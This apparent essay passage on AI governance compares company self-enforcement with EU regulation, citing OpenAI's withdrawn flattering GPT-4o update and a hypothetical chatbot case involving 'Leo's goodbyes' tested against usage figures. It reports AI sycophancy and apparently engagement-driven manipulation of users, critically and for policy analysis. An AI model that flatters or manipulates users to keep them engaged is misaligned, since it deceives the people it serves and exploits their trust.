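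OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which shows why self-enforcement can fail. The company later promised to hold back models for behavioural problems. This promise covers far more than the European ban because it doesn't depend on significant harm, but OpenAI still decides whether a problem is serious enough to delay a model with good ratings.

A company can enforce its own rules quickly. OpenAI withdrew that update within days, whereas a regulator would have needed time to gather evidence and hear the company's side. A company can also see its training data and run experiments on its own product.

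European law gives companies some reason to write good rules. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards and to rule out prohibited uses in their terms. It also says that following industry standards can help prevent unintended harm. A regulator judging whether a company took suitable precautions would get the most useful evidence from what the company did when its rules conflicted with its usage figures. In Grace's case, that evidence would be the tests the company ran on Leo's goodbyes and whether it changed the goodbyes after seeing the results.
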